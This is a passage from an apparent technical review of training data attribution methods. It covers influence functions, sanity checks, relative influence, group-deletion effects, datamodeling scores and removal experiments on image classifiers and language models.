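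The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas were for plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries over part of earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

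| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
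| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but at the higher learning rates three of the four models still had correlations below 0.3. Most of the remaining error came from assuming a linear response to deletion. That error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the deletion and the end of training. Rounding errors and other hardware effects were small. When very few steps remained, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. This fits the *MathaMAGICal* results, where scores were accurate over 100 steps but poor over all of training.

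Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. It can already account for the Adam family of optimizers, but it too relies on a linear estimate, and even an exact derivative can miss the effect of a full deletion. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, b moves away from 0 only because of the second example. If training stops when b has reached 0.993, the exact derivative predicts that deleting the second example would lower b by only 0.034, but b would actually have stayed at 0. Even at half its weight, the example would have brought b to 0.92, so the derivative at full weight is a poor guide to the effect of removing the example entirely.

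It may be possible to flag such errors without retraining. Deng and colleagues estimated the error for each training example using only the original run. In small MNIST networks, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error in the predicted parameter change.

### Influence at different stages of training

A training example's effect can also change during a single run. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then closer relatives such as dogs and cats. The dog example helped the network predict the sparrow's features while it was learning what animals have in common, but made those predictions worse once it was learning to tell mammals from birds.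 Retraining without the dog showed the same reversal. Removing an example for a short period had the largest effect when that period matched the peak in the example's estimated influence.

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved during training. They used a variant of influence functions that needs no inverse Hessian. It varies the parameters slightly around a checkpoint and measures how much the losses on two pieces of text rise and fall together. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets and similar marks helped the model predict each other, but this effect soon reversed. Influence between tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the text began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell, which matches the period when these models learn to continue repeated patterns.

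The evidence for the language models is less direct, because the retraining check covered only the small linear network. But a separate experiment on a small language model supports the idea that timing matters. Giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the model began to learn them sped up learning much more than doing so earlier.

A score from the finished model describes only the last of these stages. If two runs reach the same stage at different times, stopping both after the same number of steps could give the same example a positive score in one run and a negative score in the other. Adding up influence over the whole run avoids depending on the last stage, but Lee and colleagues warn that opposite effects may then cancel. An example that lowers the loss by 0.3 early on and raises it by 0.3 later would score zero. That score may correctly predict the effect of retraining without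 the example, but it hides the example's effect in both stages.

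## Sanity checks: dependence on the model and sense to the reader

Comparing influence scores with the results of retraining takes many training runs, and retraining noise can still make the comparison inconclusive. A *sanity check* takes less computation and tests whether an explanation meets some minimal requirement. Failing counts against a method if the requirement is fair, but passing proves little because a poor method can also meet a minimal requirement.

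Sanity checks for instance-level explanations concern both *faithfulness*, how far an explanation reflects what produced the prediction, and *plausibility*, how far it makes sense to the reader. Nearest neighbours in pixel space are often plausible, but they don't depend on the model, so they can't be faithful. Conversely, a training example can strongly affect a prediction and still look irrelevant to the reader.

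### Three tests

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed one check of faithfulness and two of plausibility for explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar training images were cats".

The *randomization test* scores every training example twice for the same input, once with the trained model and once with a copy that has random parameters. Only the trained model has learned to predict, so the rank correlation between the two sets of scores should be close to zero. A method that ignores the model gets a correlation of exactly 1. Adebayo and colleagues designed this test in 2018 for methods that highlight important pixels.

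The *class test* checks whether the training example with the highest score has the label that the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will doubt the model even when it is right.

The *subclass test* is stricter. It randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, trains a model on the merged labels, and checks whether the top training example comes from the same original class as the input. If cats and trucks are merged into one class, the top training example for a cat should still be a cat. The test uses only correct predictions and assumes that the model still distinguishes the original classes internally. Hanawa and colleagues plotted their models' internal representations and found clusters for the original classes, though the clusters were vague for photographs and news articles.

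They ran the tests on two sets of images, two of text and two of tabular data, with a logistic regression and at least one neural network for each. The networks in the class tests for influence functions were small, with at most 27,000 parameters. They repeated each test ten times on random samples of 500 test inputs. The table gives the average success rates.

| Method | Randomization test | Class test | Subclass test |
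|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence (a normalized variant) | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours in the raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |

Influence functions pass the randomization test, with average correlations within 0.06 of zero on every data set. They do worse on both plausibility tests than nearest neighbours, which do not use the model.

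The averages also hide that influence functions passed the class test about 53% of the time on logistic regressions but only 21% on neural networks. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) point out in *DualView* that random scores would pass at a rate of one divided by the number of classes, if the classes are equally common. The next table compares the networks' results with that rate.

| Network trained on | Random scores | Influence function | Relative influence | Gradient cosine |
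|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Questions | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| News articles | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle measurements | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Image segments | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On four of the six networks, the top example's label matched the prediction no more often than a random label would. When Hanawa and colleagues required all ten top examples to have the predicted class, influence functions passed at most 1% of the time on these networks.

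### Why the same few examples top many lists

Influence functions fail the plausibility tests largely because of a few training examples with very large gradients. Let a(z) = H^(−1/2) g(z) be the gradient of z after multiplying by the inverse square root of the Hessian. The influence score is then

score(z, t) = (1/n) · |a(t)| · |a(z)| · cos(a(t), a(z))

where the bars denote length. For a given test input, |a(t)| is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the length of a(z) times the cosine. Suppose a typical, closely related example has length 1 and cosine 0.9, while an outlier has length 50 and cosine 0.05. The outlier wins by 2.5 to 0.9, although its gradient is almost perpendicular to that of the test input. It will also top the list for many other inputs, since a cosine slightly above zero is enough.

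Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions in their CIFAR-10 network selected almost only training images with very long vectors, whatever the class of the test image. Such images were rare in the training set.

When *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, only 2,279 different training images appeared. The network gave these training images' own labels an average probability of just 0.43, so it fitted many of them badly.

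These examples may be poor explanations even if influence functions correctly identify them as the ones whose removal most affects the test loss. Barshan and colleagues checked this on a logistic regression for MNIST by removing the top example for each of 100 test images and retraining. The loss on the test image rose by 0.0106 on average, more than when they removed the top examples chosen by other methods. The outliers did help these predictions, but they also affected the rest of the model.

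### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues proposed *relative influence* to find examples whose effect is more specific to the prediction. They ask which training example could change the test loss most if the parameters may move only a small distance δ. Giving z extra weight ε moves the parameters by ε|H⁻¹g(z)| and changes the test loss by ε|g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)|, ignoring the sign. The limit on the distance means that ε can be at most δ/|H⁻¹g(z)|, so the largest possible change in the loss is

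δ · |g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)| / |H⁻¹g(z)|

Since δ is the same for every example, this amounts to dividing each influence score by the distance that the example moves the parameters. A second version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses. It gives the cosine of a(t) and a(z), the unit-normalized score that TrackStar also uses. Hanawa and colleagues tested this second version.

With either version, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had more than 8,200 different top examples, and the network gave the labels of these examples an average probability above 0.9. In the retraining experiment on MNIST, removing the top example by relative influence raised the test loss by about 0.0085, roughly 80% as much as removing the top example by ordinary influence. The parameters moved only a tenth as far, so the removal had much less effect on everything else.

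The lists also became easier to understand. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess the language of surnames and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". For a red truck that another network had mistaken for a car, relative influence returned red cars of a similar shape, which suggests why the network made the error.

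Relative influence doesn't always solve the problem. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, it passed the class test only 12% of the time on the CIFAR-10 network, barely above chance. Barshan and colleagues had found visually similar images for a comparable network, but they judged resemblance from individual cases. They also used heavy damping (0.1), which brings relative influence closer to the cosine of the raw gradients, and that cosine easily passed the class test on CIFAR-10.

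In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead score training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about an input without them. This gives credit to examples that make the model more certain of its prediction, rather than to mislabelled ones.

### Is the class test fair?

A perfectly accurate ranking can fail the class test. This can happen with a model that has one parameter, w, and classifies numbers as positive or negative. The model gives a number x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of being positive. Its training data are +2, labelled positive, and −1, labelled negative. Training minimises the sum of the two losses plus a penalty of 0.915w², which gives w = 0.5.

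The model correctly classifies −1.5 as negative. Retraining without −1 raises the loss on this prediction by 0.073, and retraining without +2 raises it by 0.142. The positive number +2 therefore helps this negative prediction about twice as much as −1 does, because it does more to teach the model that the sign matters. An explanation that correctly ranked +2 first would fail the test.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, make the same objection in general terms. A model learning to recognise cats needs pictures without cats as much as pictures with them, so examples of either class can be responsible for a prediction.

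Koh and Liang found real cases of this kind, in which images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish and images of 7s harmed a classifier's prediction for another 7. The two most helpful images for the fish shared the distinctive features of a clownfish, so this prediction would probably pass the class test, which looks only at the top example. A test of the whole list would count the dogs against the explanation, even though the network may well have learned from them what a fish does not look like.

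The test can also be too easy. Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of gradient cosine using logistic regression, where the gradient for an example is its input multiplied by its *residual*. The residual is the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the labelled class. Hence

cos(g(t), g(z)) = cos(residual of t, residual of z) × cos(input t, input z)

An example's residual is negative only for the labelled class. The cosine between two examples' residuals is therefore at least zero if they share a label, and often negative if they don't.

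This holds whether or not the model has learned anything. If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, the cosine between residuals is about 1 for examples with the same label and −0.11 for examples with different labels. The cosine between two images is never negative, so the top example will have the predicted class. Gradient cosine therefore scores nearly perfectly on the class test partly because its formula includes the label.

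The subclass test avoids this problem because the model never receives the original labels. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that residuals alone did no better than chance on this test. But chance can be higher than one divided by the number of original classes. When ten classes are merged into two groups of five, a method that always finds the right group but otherwise picks at random will pass 20% of the time. With four classes, it will pass 50% of the time. Gradient cosine scored 43% on the CIFAR-10 network, well above 20%, but its 65% on news articles is less impressive compared with 50%.

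The class and subclass tests give good reason not to present the training examples with the highest influence scores as "similar cases". They do not show that the scores are unfaithful, because an example from another class may have had the largest effect on the prediction.

### What the randomization test shows

The randomization test, which compares scores from a trained model and a random one, addresses faithfulness more directly. But influence functions may pass it only because their scores change whenever anything about the model changes. We therefore need to know how well the scores agree between two trained models.

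Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how much influence scores depend on a network's initial parameters. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and computed the scores with the exact inverse of the damped Hessian. Scores from networks that differed only in their initial parameters had an average Spearman correlation of 0.014. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 26% of their members, compared with 10% expected by chance. Scores based on the cosine similarity between gradients had a correlation of 0.867.

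Influence scores from two networks trained on the same task thus disagreed about as much as scores from a trained and a random network did in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues. The near-zero correlation in those tests is therefore weak evidence that influence scores reflect what the model learned. A near-zero correlation is better evidence for gradient cosine, whose scores agreed closely between trained networks and not at all between trained and random ones. The two studies used different networks and data, so a proper comparison would measure both correlations in one experiment.

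Low agreement between trained networks does not prove that the scores are wrong, since the leave-one-out effects were almost as unstable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.037. Karthikeyan and Søgaard then averaged each method's scores over two separate sets of 20 networks and compared the averages. On digits, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.595 for leave-one-out effects but stayed near zero for influence functions. If the instability came only from retraining noise, averaging should have raised both correlations. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also noticed that small changes in damping altered the influence scores a lot, so part of the problem is probably numerical.

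A good method can also fail the randomization test. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) computed scores from networks with random parameters and used them to predict the results of training on random subsets. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all did better than chance, and TRAK did best. Part of a training example's effect evidently depends on the data and the architecture, which are the same before and after training, so a good method could give somewhat similar rankings for a trained and a random model.

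Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller difference when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text. TRAK scores computed from the model before fine-tuning had a linear datamodeling score of 0.18, compared with 0.16 after. But that measure averages over many possible training runs, so it provides little evidence about whether the TRAK scores explain one particular model.

Research on pixel-based explanations has encountered similar difficulties. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that explanations can look deceptively similar after randomization because some of the input's structure survives in the random network, and it therefore omits a common measure of image similarity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomization test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

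A related check is to train a second model on shuffled labels. Its explanations should differ from the original model's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found this check reported only for explanations based on input features, but notes that it could extend to other types of explanation. It would be a weak test of influence scores, because the label of each training example enters its gradient directly, so shuffling the labels would change the scores even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

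### Planting a known cause

Karthikeyan and Søgaard propose a check in which the experimenter knows why the model made its prediction. They added a small mark, or *trigger*, to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1. The network learned to classify marked 0s as 1s. The marked training images should influence these predictions more than ordinary 0s or 1s do.

This test is fairer than the class test, because the comparison includes unmarked images with the same label as the prediction. Every method, including influence functions, passed on the digits when results were averaged over 20 networks. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with the handwritten letters A and B, only TracIn and gradient cosine passed. They compared average scores for groups of images, so a pass doesn't guarantee that a marked image would appear at the top of a particular list.

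Yolcu and colleagues use a stricter version. They mark some training images of one class, add the same mark to test images from other classes, and keep the test images that the network assigns to the marked class. A method passes on an image if the top training example is a marked one, which would happen only 3% of the time with random scores.

A planted mark is an unusually simple cause that many training examples share and a network can easily learn. Sindlinger and colleagues have since applied the same idea to natural properties of text, such as grammatical patterns and facts. They retrained the model without these properties to confirm where it had learned them.

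### Whether the explanations help people

The class and subclass tests rest on assumptions about what readers find convincing, which only studies with people can check. Hanawa and colleagues cite an experiment by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in which similar cases gave users more confidence in a model's predictions than a list of contributing features did. Barshan and colleagues mention two studies from 2019. In one, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed people the most influential training examples alongside a prediction and measured their trust in the model. In the other, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook compared how different kinds of examples affected trust.

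More trust helps only when the prediction is right. A list of convincing training examples for a wrong prediction could make the reader less likely to notice the error. A more useful experiment would measure whether the explanation makes people more likely to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

Which training examples are most useful to show probably depends on the reader. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist looking for faulty training data may want the outliers that ordinary influence finds, while relative influence would serve an end user better. They call for a large user study to compare the two. The study should also show some participants the nearest neighbours in the raw input. If those help people just as much, the benefit comes from seeing similar cases rather than from learning what influenced the model.

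## Removal experiments

A removal experiment tests a ranking of training examples by influence. The experimenter scores every training example for a prediction, or for a set of related predictions, deletes the k examples with the highest scores, and retrains the model on the rest. If the ranking is right, the retrained model should do worse on the same inputs. Training on less data can itself hurt performance, so the experimenter also retrains without k random examples and compares the two drops in performance.

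Beating random deletion is weak evidence for the influence scores, because deleting the input's nearest neighbours might beat it too. A stricter test adds a third model, retrained without the k examples most similar to the input by some simple measure, such as shared words. If deleting the top-ranked examples weakens the prediction more than deleting the similar ones, the scores contain information that the similarity measure does not.

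A larger drop shows that the group contains data the prediction depended on, but it is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose 10,000 sentences out of 2.4 million matter for a prediction, and a method's top 60,000 include 5,000 of them. A random 60,000 would include about 250. The method would easily beat random deletion, yet eleven out of twelve sentences on its list would be irrelevant. The order within the group also hardly affects the result, so TRAK could do well in such an experiment despite the ranking errors that Tong and colleagues identified.

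### Why groups are easier to measure and harder to predict

Removing examples in groups makes their effect easier to distinguish from retraining noise. In the earlier example, the loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one training example raised it by 0.002, so detecting the effect took thousands of runs. If 100 such examples have effects that add up, deleting them all raises the loss by 0.2. That is 2.8 standard errors with just one run with the examples and one without.

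The effect of removing several examples together often differs from the sum of their separate effects, though, because examples can stand in for one another. Suppose a model has one parameter, b, and two identical training examples, each with the loss ½(b − 1)², plus a weak penalty of 0.05b² that pulls b towards zero. Minimising the total loss, including the penalty, gives b = 0.952 with both copies, 0.909 with one and 0 with neither. Deleting either copy raises the loss on an identical test example by only 0.003, while deleting both raises it by 0.499.

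A list based on perfectly accurate leave-one-out effects could therefore omit both copies, although the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

Influence functions predict the effect of deleting a group by adding up the effects of its members. The next table compares their predictions for b with the true changes. It includes the rescaled estimates of Rubinstein and Hopkins, which divide by 1 − h, where h is the leverage (0.476 for each copy).

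| Deleted | Ordinary influence | Rescaled influence | True change in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.023 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| Both copies | −0.045 | −0.087 | −0.952 |

Rescaling gives the exact answer for removing one copy. For removing both, the rescaled estimate is too small by a factor of 11 and the ordinary estimate by a factor of 21.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives the factor for two-class models such as logistic regression. It uses the *Newton approximation*, which recalculates the Hessian without the deleted group before estimating the change in the parameters. For m identical copies, the Newton approximation equals the ordinary estimate divided by 1 − mh, so with m = 2 and h = 0.476 it is about 21 times as large. The factor is largest when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same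 direction as the deleted group, so influence functions can make their largest underestimates for the groups that matter most.

### Group effects in logistic regression

On real data, the problem was smaller than this theory allows. Koh and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to five data sets, including spam emails, handwritten digits and photographs of dogs and fish. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, and others were meant to make the estimate fail by combining examples with similar features, similar gradients or large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

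The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, but the predicted sizes were often far off. Influence functions usually underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal should have lowered the test loss.

The wide range of group sizes probably raised the correlation, since removing a quarter of the data will tend to have larger predicted and actual effects than removing a four-hundredth. In the same paper, Koh and colleagues also grouped 392,702 sentence pairs by the crowdworker who had written them and compared the predicted and actual effects of deleting a worker's examples. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. Group size can't easily explain these correlations, because the number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

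High correlation is not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton approximation have opposite signs for some groups. They left open why influence estimates do so much better on real data, and whether they also do so for neural networks.

Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an answer to the first question. If most examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h multiplies all the scores by nearly the same number, so the ordinary scores are too small but in the right order. Where leverage varies, the order can also be wrong. In a classifier of cat and dog photographs, the relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen, and a group with a higher predicted effect than another often had a smaller actual effect. The rescaled scores stayed close to the actual effects.

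In logistic regression, the correction takes almost no extra computation. The leverage of an example with input x and predicted probability p is p(1 − p) x · H⁻¹x, where H here is the Hessian of the summed loss, and calculating it takes one product with the inverse Hessian. A strong penalty on large parameters made the ordinary and rescaled scores agree, because the penalty then supplies most of the curvature, so deleting examples barely changes the curvature.

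Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that rescaled scores approximate the Newton result if different examples pull the model in nearly perpendicular directions. Duplicates pull it in the same direction, so the proof does not cover them. For random data with n examples and d features, a rough calculation suggests that the approximation holds for groups much smaller than n/√d, which is about 210 for their 9,600 photographs with 2,048 features, or 2% of the data. All the models in their experiments were logistic regressions, mostly on features from a pretrained network, so how much rescaling helps in a deep network trained end to end is unknown.

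### The linear datamodeling score

For deep networks, researchers usually delete random groups of training examples and calculate the linear datamodeling score, which is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Each subset typically contains half the data, the actual output is averaged over several training seeds, and the final score is averaged over many test examples (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*).

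Suppose there are five subsets, with predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and actual ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Five subsets are far too few for a real test. Random scores would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in fifteen, because 8 of the 120 possible orders do. With few subsets, the Spearman correlation is also biased, typically towards zero. The unbiased formula that Vary and colleagues recommend gives 1.0 for the same ranks, which mostly shows how little can be concluded from five subsets. Their own reference data for CIFAR-10 use 12,000 trained models, 40 for each of 300 subsets.

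Retraining noise lowers this score too. Let v be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With R runs per subset, the noise divides the Pearson correlation by √(1 + v/R). The table gives the median v that Vary and colleagues estimated for three networks, and the highest correlation a perfect method could reach at that v.

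| Network and data | Noise ratio v | Ceiling with 1 run | Ceiling with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A low score on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due in large part to noise, while a low score on the two language models is mostly due to the method. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate v from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

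The datamodeling score can also miss the effect of duplicates. A random half of the data leaves out both copies of a pair about a quarter of the time, but all of ten copies only about once in a thousand. An experiment with a few hundred subsets would probably never remove all ten copies together, so it could not show how much the model depends on them as a group. Because the score covers the entire training set, it can also hide errors in the ten or twenty examples that a reader sees.

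### Scores on deep networks

For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC influence scores over ten trained models and obtained a datamodeling score of 0.464. An earlier result for the same set-up was 0.468. Correcting for retraining noise would raise the 0.464 only to about 0.48. At a correlation of 0.464, the predictions are useful but account for only about a fifth of the variation between retrained models. MAGIC's much higher score on Gemma-2B is not directly comparable, because that test fixed the seed.

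In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compared methods on GPT-2 under the same conditions. They measured the datamodeling score and ran a removal experiment, in which they deleted the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and recorded how much worse it predicted held-out text. EK-FAC did best among the methods that scale to models with billions of parameters, ahead of K-FAC and TracIn. Their own method compresses the gradients, storing 384 kilobytes per training example instead of 162 megabytes, and its datamodeling score was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC.

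Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion parameters required too much compute, so Heo and colleagues checked how closely each compressed ranking matched the EK-FAC ranking. On GPT-2, configurations that agreed better with EK-FAC at the top of the ranking also tended to have higher datamodeling scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to compare ways of compressing gradients. However, this check can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself, and they ran no retraining test to measure those errors in the larger models.

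Results for image networks are less settled. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tested EK-FAC, TRAK, gradient similarity and a Bayesian variant that avoids the Hessian on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Repeating the whole experiment with five seeds changed the datamodeling scores substantially, but within each seed, EK-FAC, gradient similarity and the Bayesian variant gave consistent results. The paper concludes that either the datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effect of individual examples. Vary and colleagues later measured a high noise ratio on the same kind of network. This favours the first explanation, at least in part, because noise in the retrained models would shift the scores of all the methods together.

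### Deleting the sentences behind a grammatical preference

The largest removal experiment of this kind on a language model concerns grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The dress crumples" and "The dresses crumples", covering 15 grammatical patterns. A model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

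For each pattern, Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by its effect on the model's preference, averaged over 307 to 462 pairs. They normalized the scores, as in relative influence. They then used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain the pattern, and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the data. They retrained the model from the same initialization with the same data order and tested it on pairs not used in the scoring. They did this for five models with different initializations.

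One of the two main controls deleted 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. The other deleted the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to BM25, a standard measure from search engines. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for five of the patterns.

| Pattern | All data | Random deleted | Similar words deleted | Influential deleted | Extra drop against random |
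|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agree ("The dress crumples") | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
| Determiner and noun agree ("those horses") | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
| "Ever" requires "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Reflexive at the front ("It's herself who Karen criticized") | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

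Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences with similar words had little effect in most cases, so the scores measured more than shared vocabulary.

Deleting the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. In the sanity checks, the same few outliers topped the lists for many different inputs. If that had happened here, every deletion would have substantially lowered accuracy on every pattern.

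Accuracy on the fronted reflexive fell to 6.3%. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so the retrained models strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The five patterns with the biggest extra drops all ended below 50%. Deleting only the sentences that favour the right answer leaves those that favour the wrong one, which can make a model prefer the wrong answer. Drops were generally larger for patterns on which the original models did less well. Dai and colleagues caution that in such cases the deletion may merely have shifted the models' preferences about the templates used to build the test pairs.

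Another control was to delete a random 60,000 sentences containing the pattern itself, for the five patterns with enough of them. This reduced accuracy less than deleting the influential sentences without the pattern. With subjects such as "a sketch of lights", where a second noun separates the subject from its verb, accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.1% for the full data. This does not show that the deleted sentences were unimportant, because they made up only 13% of the sentences with that pattern, and the model could learn the same thing from the other 87%.

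This is strong evidence for the ranking of groups, but it only weakly supports claims about single sentences. For two patterns, Dai and colleagues also deleted just the top 20,000 sentences, which produced about 60% of the extra drop from deleting 60,000. Sentences near the top therefore seem to matter more on average, but 20,000 is still a very large group. The scores also concerned a general preference over hundreds of pairs, not one prediction, and Dai and colleagues note that the experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

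The main obstacle to finer tests is the computing time they require. Training all the models took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors, while fitting EK-FAC and scoring the sentences took 190 hours on less powerful ones.

### Finding mislabelled data

In a related test, the experimenter corrects mislabelled examples among those ranked highest, instead of deleting them. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails. They simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Checking emails in order of influence score, highest first, uncovered the flipped labels faster and restored more accuracy on new emails than checking them in order of training loss, highest first, or at random. The result held over 40 repeats with different labels flipped.

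The ranking used each email's influence on its own loss, since a person cleaning the data may have no test set. For logistic regression this score is

score(z, z) = (1/n) r² (x · H⁻¹x)

where x is the email's input and r is the probability that the model assigns to the label the email does not have. The training loss depends only on r. Influence adds the factor x · H⁻¹x, which is large for emails with unusual words. That probably explains its advantage. A model can fit a mislabelled email by attaching weight to a rare word that occurs in hardly any other email, and the training loss then looks harmless. The extra factor partly makes up for this.

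This formula doesn't include a test prediction, so it produces a single ranking of the whole training set, whereas explaining predictions requires a different ranking for each one. If we replaced every influence score with the training example's influence on itself, we would find just as many flipped labels, but every email the model classified would get the same explanation. Success at cleaning data therefore can't show that the scores identify the examples behind a particular prediction.

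Rubinstein and Hopkins took a photograph of a vehicle from the test set, added it to the training data with the wrong label (car instead of truck, or the reverse), and trained a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. They then compared the predicted and actual effects of deleting the added photograph on the model's output for it. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, while rescaled influence functions came much closer. The experimenters knew which training example had distorted the prediction, but it was the same picture as the test photograph, so a nearest-neighbour search in pixel space would also have found it.

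## Whether influential text carries the relevant content

Someone who asks why a language model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" probably expects to see training sentences that state this fact. A ranking is *relevant* if its top examples contain the fact or pattern that the output depends on. Removal experiments do not test relevance, because deleting a group of examples can weaken a prediction even if none of them contains that fact or pattern.

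A text can affect an output without stating the fact behind it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The top-ranked passage says he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess but does not confirm it. A text that does state the fact may have almost no effect of its own if many others state it too. The scores may therefore be correct even when the top-ranked texts look irrelevant, but a list of such texts is a poor explanation for a reader who wants to know where the model learned the fact.

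### The first studies of large language models

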